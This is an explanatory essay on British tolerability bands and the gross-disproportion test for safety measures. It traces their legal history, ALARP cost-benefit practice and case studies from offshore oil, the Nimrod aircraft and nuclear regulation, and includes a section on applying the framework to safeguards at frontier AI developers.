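# Tolerability bands and gross-disproportion tests for deciding which safeguards frontier AI developers must adopt

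## What are tolerability bands and the gross-disproportion test?

British safety regulation uses tolerability bands and the gross-disproportion test to decide how much an employer, or anyone else in charge of a dangerous activity, must do to make it safer. The bands sort risks into three zones: intolerable, tolerable only if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. The test defines "reasonably practicable" by requiring the operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English judges set out the test in 1949, in a case about a death in a coal mine. The bands came nearly forty years later, when a regulator had to explain to the public what risks it allowed at nuclear power stations.

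### A rock fall and a pair of scales

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. The material fell because a fossilised tree, which nobody could see, was hard and slippery and had not bound to the material around it.

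The Coal Mines Act 1911 obliged a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every such roadway. The duty was absolute, with one exception. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case, the owner escaped liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. The Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant and whether the National Coal Board had proved its case. The Board argued that the wall had looked strong and firm, and that if the law required support here, it would require support along every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

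The court rejected this framing. The owner had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, and the Board lost because it had not assessed which ones did or what the work would cost.

Lord Justice Asquith explained how to weigh risk against sacrifice in a passage of *Edwards v National Coal Board* that regulators and courts still cite. "Reasonably practicable", he said, is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident, the mine owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the two are in "gross disproportion", so that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has discharged the burden of proof.

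The test deliberately favors safety measures. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an owner could refuse any measure that cost slightly more than it was worth. Under Asquith's rule, the excess has to be gross. He did not say how large that is, and regulators have since tried to express it as a multiple, called the disproportion factor. This preference for precaution extends beyond mining cases. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that English judges, when they balance costs and benefits at all, often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately, not just marginally, greater than its benefits.

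### From the mine to all work

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the phrase "reasonably practicable" from mines to almost every workplace in Britain. It places general duties on employers and the self-employed to protect both workers and members of the public whom the work may affect. An employer must, for example, provide and maintain equipment and working methods that are safe and free of health risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaching these duties is a crime. Regulations made under the Act can impose duties without that qualification.

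*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, interprets these duties. HSE treats the statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) and the engineers' phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as the same concept. SFAIRP qualifies what the employer must do, and ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once the employer has done it. In HSE's view, an employer whose precautions fail the gross-disproportion test has broken the duty. HSE also relied on a court ruling that "risk" in section 3 of the Act, which protects the public, means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. A regulator therefore need not wait until somebody is exposed.

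Most employers never quantify the two sides of Asquith's comparison. HSE starts from good practice, meaning the measures that codes, official guidance and recognised industry standards already set for a hazard. It expects those measures regardless of any particular risk estimate, because it assumes that whoever adopted the standard weighed cost against risk at the time. Explicit comparison is used where no good practice exists, or where existing practice leaves the risk poorly controlled.

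### The three bands

The bands grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the proposal, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. Until then, experts had mostly kept such discussions to themselves. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point. HSE chose the word "tolerable" carefully. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is".

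The 2001 document extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general. In it, HSE called the top band "unacceptable", which means the same as "intolerable". The figures below give one person's risk of death in a year.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
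| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Assess the risk, adopt every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and review the result periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep the existing controls working, and still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE would not usually press an operator to do more in the bottom band, but the duty under the 1974 Act still applies there. If a cheap improvement is available, the operator must make it.

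HSE set these numbers by judgement rather than by formula. It based the workers' limit on what people already accepted, finding that around 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily tolerated. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher one. HSE judged that the limit for the public, on whom others impose the risk, should be at least ten times lower, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't worry most people or change how they behave.

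Michael Barnes, the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted the middle figure tightened to 1 in 100,000 for people living near the new station. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that a new design could broadly achieve it. A regulator can therefore hold new technology to a stricter standard than old without moving the bands.

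HSE called the figures for its boundaries "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and confined them to risks of death. It added that the upper limits "rarely bite", and most industries were already well inside them. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and about 1 in 389,000 for service workers. HSE could still act when the average risk was below the broadly acceptable line. The public's average risk of death from domestic gas was that low, at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE kept taking enforcement action because landlords who skipped safety checks were endangering their tenants, often young people.

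The numbers are only guidelines, but they have remained in use. Burnup and Smith, two consultants in industrial risk, report that industry widely uses the 2001 document to set the boundaries of the three regions. HSE's web page for *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated in July 2024, still presents it as the regulator's decision-making process, though not as something the average employer needs to read.

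### Why there are two devices

The bands and the test serve different purposes, though they are easy to confuse because the usual diagram shows both. Either could exist without the other, as in Edwards, which had a test but no bands.

Above the upper limit, a firm can't justify a risk by showing that the remedy is too expensive. Suppose a process exposes each worker to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 500, and the only remedy would bankrupt the firm. Under Asquith's test alone, the firm might win, because a sufficiently expensive remedy can be grossly disproportionate even to a large risk. But HSE wrote in its nuclear document that for the more serious risks, employers must meet a basic standard "at all costs", even if meeting it puts them out of business. If the risk were 1 in 5,000, the firm would be within the limit, but it would still have to take a further measure that would halve the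 risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. HSE also expected effort to rise with the danger, so an operator just below the limit should spend proportionately more on a given improvement than one near the bottom of the band.

HSE acknowledged that the two devices rest on different moral ideas. The upper limit is based on equity, the idea that everyone has a claim to a certain level of protection, however profitable the activity. The test is based on utility, weighted towards safety. HSE thought neither was adequate alone. Fixed limits can push regulators into planning around unrealistic worst cases, while a pure comparison of costs and benefits puts no ceiling on the risk a person might have to bear.

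The limit applies "whatever the cost" unless there are exceptional reasons. HSE's own example was the emergency services, who may enter the intolerable region for a short time to save life. The limit still rules out the ordinary commercial argument that safety is too expensive.

### Moving the approach to AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use a British government definition under which a frontier system matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so which systems qualify changes as the technology advances. They argue that much of the danger could stem from a few decisions by these companies, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a finished model. A regulator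 can identify these decisions and check at each one whether the developer has done enough.

A developer can adopt several kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep thieves from copying the trained model. Misuse filters block dangerous requests or answers, and monitoring looks for abuse by users and for harmful actions by the model itself. Containment limits the computers, tools and networks that a model can reach. A developer can also delay a release until it has better protections, or restrict access to customers it has vetted. The main drawbacks of a filter are the engineering work it requires and the harmless requests it refuses by mistake. Delaying or restricting a release reduces the developer's revenue and deprives outsiders of any good the model would have done them.

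The harms Koessler and colleagues name are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. In their hypothetical case, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Edwards's roadway threatened whoever was walking along it, whereas the victims here could be anywhere, most would have no connection with the company, and a single event could kill a great many of them.

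Because of that last feature, HSE's figures fit AI poorly. As an illustration, if an event had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing a million people, and the risk were spread evenly over a world population of eight billion, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 80 million. That is far inside the broadly acceptable band, but hardly anyone would call the event itself acceptable. Bands for AI would therefore need limits on societal risk (the yearly chance of single events that kill many people) and somebody with the authority to set them.

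HSE could base its numbers on the death rates of miners, divers and motorists. For AI, Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that risk estimates were still highly unreliable, and they recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things. It is unclear whether such a threshold can mark the edge of a band, because it measures what a model can do and not how likely anyone is to be hurt. Most British employers can follow good practice instead of doing the calculation, but good practice is hardest to find for hazards that are new or little studied. Without it, a developer has to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, as Asquith described. The result then depends on which costs count, whether the benefits of releasing a model count, and how far out of proportion a safeguard must be before the developer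 may refuse it. It also matters who has to prove the answer. In 1949 the mine owner did, and an AI law could put the burden on the developer or leave it with the regulator.

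## How is it decided that a measure costs too much for the safety it buys?

An operator applies the gross-disproportion test only after several other steps. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), which represents companies whose pipelines could cause a major accident, sets out the whole procedure for them in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). UKOPA took the order of the steps from Ireland's utilities regulator.

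### From hazard to comparison

The operator begins by identifying what could go wrong. For example, a digger might break a gas pipeline and the escaping gas might ignite. HSE expects employers to consider only hazards that could foreseeably cause harm, because assessing every conceivable one would take a lot of work and achieve very little. A foreseeable event can still be unlikely. Whether an employer has to plan for an earthquake, for example, depends on what it would do to the people at risk.

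Good practice comes next, before any calculation. HSE does not let an employer use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless the employer can show that its alternative works at least as well. HSE also does not assume that a practice is good because a whole industry follows it, and it may stop accepting an established standard once new technology makes a higher one practicable.

If the pipeline could still cause a major accident, the operator estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the limits of the middle band. If the risk falls inside the band, the operator must look for further measures. UKOPA's examples are more frequent patrols along the route, protective slabs over the pipe, and thicker-walled pipe. For each measure, the operator estimates how much risk it would remove, then what it would cost, and compares the two. If the operator rejects a measure, it must record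 why. Where nobody can estimate the benefit with enough confidence, UKOPA tells operators to apply the precautionary principle, so uncertainty alone does not excuse them from acting.

The comparison also needs a baseline, and HSE normally uses the present situation. For a plant that hasn't been built, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. It is a mistake for an operator to reject a measure only because it would cost too much to apply everywhere, and the National Coal Board made much the same mistake in *Edwards*. If slabs along an entire pipeline would cost too much, HSE still expects the operator to consider them for the stretches where the risk is high or the work is cheap.

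If several measures pass the test, the operator must choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, even if a less protective option is much cheaper. If a business could not exist in any recognisable form without a particular design, HSE would not reject the design but would ask only how far the operator could reduce its risks. HSE expected such cases to be rare.

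### Why Australian law puts cost last

Australia has written a similar order into statute. Under section 18 of the Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, a business deciding what is reasonably practicable must weigh the likelihood of the risk, the degree of harm, what it knows, or ought to know, about the risk and its remedies, and whether suitable remedies are available. Cost comes last, and the business may consider it only after assessing the risk and the available remedies. It can then ask whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

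Most Australian states use the same model law, but Victoria has its own Act. OHS Reps' *The concept of ensuring health and safety* shows that Victoria's Act also lists cost last but leaves out the words about gross disproportion.

The order matters because people who learn early that a safeguard is expensive may stop before they find out what it would achieve. Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline—Model Work Health and Safety Act*, the official guide to section 18, illustrates this with an imaginary firm that stamps metal parts on a press. Workers have to change heavy dies by hand, and the press could crush or sever a limb. The firm consults its workers, judges that such injuries are at least moderately likely, and asks suppliers what equipment exists. It then buys a computerised press that needs no manual die changes. Guards on the old press would have cost less, but workers would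 still have had to lift the heavy dies.

Safe Work Australia also says, more strongly than HSE, that cost is unlikely ever to justify refusing a suitable measure when death or serious injury is at least moderately likely. It says a firm that can't afford the measure should give up the activity.

Inspectors also have to follow the steps. *Making WHS decisions that matter* (2025), a note by the law firm Finlaysons, describes a dispute between an inspector and Catholic Healthcare over fit testing, which checks that a respirator seals against the wearer's face. The inspector issued an improvement notice without assessing whether fit testing was reasonably practicable in the company's operations. The resulting decision set the notice aside.

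### The rule as a formula

When a case does reach the final comparison, the operator must adopt the measure unless:

**cost > disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality × expected deaths averted**

For a measure that makes one kind of accident less likely, the expected number of deaths averted is the reduction in the yearly chance of the accident, multiplied by the number of people the accident would kill and the number of years the measure lasts.

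Suppose a measure lasts 20 years and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It averts (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 10 × 20 = 0.018 expected deaths. At £2 million for each death averted, the benefit is worth £36,000. If the measure costs £200,000, its cost is about 5.6 times its benefit. If the operator must spend up to 10 times the benefit, the ceiling is £360,000 and it must adopt the measure. If the factor is 3, the ceiling is £108,000 and it may refuse. These numbers are invented, but the choice of factor can decide whether a measure is required, and no statute specifies the factor.

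HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a larger accident, an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. HSE puts a price on death and on each kind of injury, and the total benefit of eliminating the explosion comes to £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000. That sum seems very small for an accident with 360 casualties because the chance of the explosion over those 25 years is only 1 in 4,000.

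UKOPA applies the same reasoning to two stretches of pipeline, again with invented costs and frequencies. It values each casualty at £2.5 million and uses a factor of 10.

| Measure | Cost per year | Expected casualties averted per year | Cost divided by benefit | UKOPA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb: patrols twice a week | £2,700 | 0.000264 | 4.1 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Suburb: 100 m of slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | 3.4 | Not grossly disproportionate |
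| Countryside: 300 m of slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | 10.1 | Borderline, so recheck the assumptions |
| Countryside: 300 m of thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | 24.9 | Grossly disproportionate |

The suburban operator therefore has to adopt patrols, slabs or both, but UKOPA doesn't say which. At a factor of 3, neither operator would have to adopt either of its measures.

HSE published its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which cover these calculations, in 2001 and made minor updates in 2003. By June 2025, it was reviewing them and described the earlier versions as historical, though it did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework (HSE, 2025). It has also withdrawn its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major-hazard sites such as chemical works. UKOPA still based its January 2026 guide on this material.

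### What is a prevented death worth?

The value of preventing a fatality is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not a price for the life of a known person. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million for a change expected to save one of them.

In 2001 HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million, derived from the government's appraisals of new road schemes. The checklist gives £1,336,800 at 2003 prices and doubles it for deaths from cancer. UKOPA reached its £2.5 million by raising the 2001 figure in line with retail prices, and it tells operators to treat the result as a minimum. HSE also expects the value to grow as people become richer, which UKOPA's adjustment leaves out.

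The £2.5 million is therefore an industry estimate. The Department for Transport publishes the official value in table RAS4001 of the UK government's road-safety data. Railways have their own figure, which the Rail Safety and Standards Board updated in 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. An operator doing a real assessment should use the current figure for its industry, but modest differences rarely change the outcome. Replacing £2 million with £2.5 million in the invented example raises the benefit from £36,000 to £45,000, and the £200,000 measure still passes at a factor of 10 and fails at 3.

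Analysts also usually discount future costs and benefits, counting a pound next year as worth less than a pound today. HSE's 2003 rates were at least 3.5% a year for costs and at most 1.5% for health and safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because the amount people would pay for safety is expected to grow. Discounting at 1.5% reduces the £36,000 benefit to about £31,000. But discounting makes a measure easier to justify if it has large costs far in the future.

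### Which costs count

An operator may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it. It may also count business lost because the plant must shut for installation or because the measure permanently slows production. HSE accepts only costs that are necessary for safety, so an operator can't reject a measure as too expensive by pricing a more elaborate version than safety requires. The costs must fall on the operator, so inconvenience to the public does not count.

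Lost income needs particular care. Suppose that an oil company stops production for a month to fit a safety valve. The oil is still in the ground and the company can sell it later, so HSE would not count the month's output as lost. The company could claim interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. If the lost production would decide the case, HSE also expects the company to show that it could not have done the work during planned maintenance. (A similar question arises when an AI developer delays a release.)

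The firm must subtract from the cost any savings that the measure brings, such as lower running costs or less damage to its own equipment. HSE normally does not count these savings as a benefit. This distinction matters because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefit. If a £200,000 measure saved the firm £20,000 in repairs, its net cost would be £180,000. If the £20,000 were counted as a benefit instead, a factor of 10 would justify another £200,000 of spending.

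HSE counts as benefits the deaths, injuries and ill health that a measure would prevent among workers and the public, and the environmental damage it would prevent where the relevant law covers it. HSE also counts the emergency response, evacuation and decontamination that the measure would avoid. If a measure reduces several risks, HSE counts all the reductions. It does not require a firm to count damage to its reputation or share price, although it observes that these often weigh heavily when firms decide whether to invest in safer technology.

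A measure can also move risk from one person to another. An extractor fan that takes fumes out of a workshop may blow them at the neighbours, and HSE subtracts that added risk from the benefit to the workers. If the measure creates a different hazard, such as the risk of falls for workers putting up protective scaffolding, the employer must deal with it separately. HSE would drop the measure if the new hazard, even when properly controlled, were worse than the old one.

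The test compares a measure's cost with the risk, and the firm's ability to pay does not count. HSE says that it must give firms "a level playing field" and so can't consider their size or finances. Otherwise a struggling company could gain a cost advantage by lawfully exposing its workers to dangers that a profitable competitor had to remove.

### How large is the disproportion factor?

Neither the British courts nor HSE has set a fixed disproportion factor. HSE starts from Lord Justice Tucker's statement in *Edwards* that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. It concluded that the factor should rise with the risk, though it acknowledged that no authoritative case had considered the question. HSE therefore decides case by case, and suggests looking at what comparable industries have done.

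HSE's inspectors still needed a starting point, so the nuclear safety directorate used figures from HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, and the directorate for other hazardous installations adopted similar rules of thumb. Industry bodies and at least one foreign regulator have since published their own.

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| HSE at the Sizewell B inquiry | Up to 3 for workers; 2 for the public at low risk and 10 at high risk |
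| HSE's checklist, for the chemical plant | More than 10 "is unlikely" |
| Ireland's utilities regulator | At least 2, with a robust justification for anything below 10 |
| UKOPA's current guide | 10, unless a company already has its own value |

A pipeline industry presentation at a meeting of UKOPA (2006) went higher, putting the factor at "rarely" more than about 30. At a factor of 30, the operator in the table could not have refused even the thicker pipe. The usual factors, between 2 and 10, are conventions, and HSE's guidance gives no calculation from which they are derived.

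The factor may also have to account for how many people die in each accident, which the formula leaves out. Expected deaths are the same whether ten accidents kill one person each or one accident kills ten. HSE believes that society minds the single large accident more, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. The obvious way to do that is to use a larger factor for accidents that could kill many people at once.

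Errors in the estimates can matter as much as the choice of factor. HSE notes that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, especially for rare major accidents, and it usually expects a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions. In the invented example, suppose the accident is three times as likely as the operator thought, both before and after the measure. The benefit rises to £108,000, and the operator must adopt the £200,000 measure even at a factor of 3. If the accident is three times less likely, the benefit falls to £12,000, and the operator may refuse the measure even at a factor of 10.

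HSE puts the burden of this uncertainty on the firm. With a disproportion factor of 3, the £200,000 cost was less than twice the £108,000 ceiling. HSE would not find that margin convincing unless the operator had already used the most cautious estimate, because a threefold error could eliminate it.

### The case against any factor above one

Many economists would set the factor at one because, in their view, money spent on a measure that costs more than the safety it buys could save more lives elsewhere. The £200,000 measure costs about £11 million per expected death averted. If other measures would avert deaths at £2 million each, the same money would avert 0.1 expected deaths instead of 0.018. The American negligence formula also in effect sets the factor at one. *Managing risks to the public*, the UK government's guidance on appraising such decisions, rests on similar reasoning. It recommends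 wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths, partly to curb risk management where the benefits do not justify the costs.

Philip Thomas, an engineer and professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, has worked with colleagues to develop an alternative to the fixed sum per death, called the J-value (J stands for "judgement"). It estimates how much life expectancy a measure adds, and how much income people could give up for that gain without becoming worse off overall. J is the measure's actual cost divided by that amount. The measure is worth its price if J is one or less, but if J is higher, the people it protects would on balance be better off keeping the money. The method gives more weight to saving a young worker with decades to live than to saving an elderly resident with a few years left, whereas a standard value per fatality treats them alike. It also has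 no built-in multiple in favour of safety, so a measure can fail the J-value test even when a factor of 10 would require it.

The objection is weaker when the money would not otherwise go to safety. A pipeline company that saves £200,000 on slabs will probably pay its shareholders more or charge its customers less. But where one budget pays for many safety measures, overspending on one leaves less for the others. Britain's state-owned rail network is close to that case. Its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reviewed how the industry weighs costs and benefits and found room for more consistency, according to its *Update letter to industry on costs and benefits of health and safety* (2025). A year later, ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026) linked this work to investment that gives value for money.

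HSE's main defence of the factor is that using a larger one at higher risks partly compensates for imprecise estimates, since mistakes there would cause more deaths. This is a reasonable argument for caution but a weak one for raising the factor with the risk, because HSE notes in the same guidance that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences, and the yearly risk from those may be low. The factor may also count caution twice, since an operator that follows HSE's advice will already have chosen pessimistic inputs before it multiplies the benefit by ten.

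The factor is easier to defend when one party imposes a risk on another. Drivers accept some danger in return for using the road, and HSE's value of preventing a fatality came from road schemes. A family living beside a pipeline may get nothing from it, and the company that profits from the pipeline decides how much to spend on protecting them. It seems fair to expect the company to spend more on protecting the family than the family would pay to protect itself. The Sizewell figures only partly fit this idea. HSE allowed a factor of 10 for members of the public at high risk and no more than 3 for workers, who earn a wage from the plant, but its factor for members of the public at low risk was 2.

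## How has the approach performed in the industries that use it?

British work has become far safer since Parliament extended the gross-disproportion test to most employers in 1974. According to HSE, 651 employees were killed at work that year, compared with 124 workers in 2024/25. But coal mining and much heavy industry disappeared over the same period, and the test covered almost all employers at once, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with. No study appears to separate the test's effect from that of other changes.

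The same problem affects safety cases, which are operators' structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on the subject offered opinions or advice on writing safety cases rather than data on whether safety cases work. The most useful evidence comes from inquiries into particular failures and from the figures regulators have collected since.

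### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster probably began at a pump. The day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening a second pump failed, and the night shift started the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. Liquid hydrocarbons leaked and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil while Piper Alpha burned, and gas pipelines burst in the heat. Smoke killed most of the victims, many of them as they waited for rescue in the living quarters.

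The 1974 Act already applied offshore, so Piper Alpha's operator, Occidental, had to do whatever was reasonably practicable. In practice, the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, enforced detailed equipment rules, and Cullen found its inspections of the platform superficial. The government accepted all 106 recommendations in his 1990 report. It moved offshore safety to HSE in 1991, and regulations in 1992 required every operator to submit a safety case. The operator had to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE had to accept the case before the operator could run the platform, although existing platforms had time to comply. Cullen's reforms kept the test but made operators apply it before an accident and show their reasoning to a specialist regulator.

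No accident on this scale has happened in British waters since, but such disasters are so rare that even several decades without one are weak evidence. Leaks of oil and gas are better evidence, because they are common enough to count and any of them might ignite. HSE began recording them systematically in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. The number of larger leaks fell to 61 in 2008/09, the lowest HSE had recorded, and rose to 85 the following year. The industry promised to halve its leaks within three years and nearly did.

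These figures show that leaks can rise sharply while every platform has an accepted safety case. They don't establish whether Cullen's reforms reduced leaks, because the series started after the reforms did. HSE's inspectors visited nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that many operators were also not properly maintaining the equipment their safety cases relied on.

The United States provides the closest thing to a comparison group. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout found that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. This favors the European approach, but the European figure covers several countries with different rules. Even within Britain, other changes came at the same time. In 1989,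 before Cullen had reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to their pipelines, a fixed requirement they could not avoid by weighing its cost against the risk.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a very hot air duct. Design changes over several decades had created this danger. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, should have identified it.

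Haddon-Cave found failures at every stage. Nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe, so they set out to document its safety and did not look hard for dangers. BAE's engineers listed a possible fire in that part of the aircraft but misjudged how likely it was. BAE presented its work as finished without making clear to its customer that about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. The ministry's project team gave the job to someone relatively junior and did not check the result properly. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, then supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

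In Haddon-Cave's view, careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Cost was not the obstacle to a remedy, since the RAF could have restricted use of the hot-air system in flight at any time, as it did after the accident. The gross-disproportion test did not protect the crew, because an operator can only weigh measures against hazards that it has found and assessed honestly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, written in-house and easy for the people running the equipment to use. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety.

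### Nuclear power and the complaint of excess

British nuclear operators and their inspectors face the opposite criticism, that they spend too much on tiny risks. In 2025 the Prime Minister appointed the economist John Fingleton to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) credited the industry with an excellent safety record but argued that ALARP sometimes requires operators to keep reducing risks even when the benefit is negligible.

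His clearest example begins with HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year. Regulators convert radiation doses into risks with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Under this model, each millisievert (mSv) of radiation adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so a risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.02 mSv. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the successor to HSE's nuclear inspectorate, adopted that figure as its yearly "basic safety objective" for anyone living near a nuclear site. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. A transatlantic flight delivers about 0.08 mSv, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures.

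ONR intended the objective as the point at which inspectors would stop asking for more, but Fingleton found that both operators and regulators treated it as a target. The objectives also became stricter in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from radiation had barely changed. Standards of good practice can tighten in a similar way when inspectors expect each new design to match the safest features of the last. When Hitachi-GE submitted a boiling-water reactor for British approval, some inspectors cited a 30 cm lifting limit from Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. One of the alternatives would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after considerable delay and expense.

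Hitachi-GE also added costly filters to the ventilation system. Fingleton puts the dose reduction at one ten-thousandth of the legal limit, which for the public would be 0.0001 mSv. If 1,000 neighbours each avoided that dose every year for 60 years, the filters would avert 0.0003 expected deaths on the linear model. At UKOPA's £2.5 million per death, the benefit would be £750, so a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending £7,500. The number of neighbours is invented, but even 100,000 would justify only £750,000.

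If the filters cost much more than that, Hitachi-GE could have refused them under the existing test. But Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments in the nuclear industry rest on qualitative arguments and that operators rarely analyse costs and benefits. Many would rather add another control than argue with the regulator, because they expect arguing to take more effort. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did push for proportionate earthquake protection on one programme, and saved about £94 million and nine months as a result. In its reply to the Taskforce's earlier work, ONR (2025) acknowledged that operators don't often challenge its decisions and said it was looking for ways to make them confident enough to do so.

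It is harder to tell how much ALARP contributes to the high cost of British nuclear power. Fingleton does not cite the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that contributors could speak openly. He also blames overlapping regulators, slow government decisions and an industry with little competition. Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped* describes a decline that began around 1970, well before HSE published its bands, and attributes it mainly to poor incentives and the state's failure to keep up with public expectations.

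### Would Britain keep the word "gross"?

Fingleton recommended changing the gross-disproportion test. He noted that the courts have been inconsistent about it. In a Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the Act. Fingleton proposed new legislation that would ask whether a measure is proportionate, taking account of whether it might prevent a desirable activity. He also wanted the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry and to direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as already ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. That direction would weaken the duty that still applies in the lowest band.

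The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) supported his recommendations in principle but made narrower commitments on this point. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, after a consultation meant to maintain the current level of protection. They kept the linear model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework of bands, and asked an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply the bands. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but in late July ONR was still waiting for its findings.

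In a consultation document, ONR (2026) had meanwhile proposed replacing its safety objectives with "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. ONR stressed that these levels are not targets for operators. The proposal would also raise the level for people living near a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. On the linear model, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of about five in a million, five times HSE's line for broadly acceptable risk. ONR based the new figure on potential doses around nuclear sites and on how accurately those doses can be measured, not on a new estimate of the harm. The government has kept the bands, while ONR proposes to stop pressing operators for improvements at a higher level of risk.

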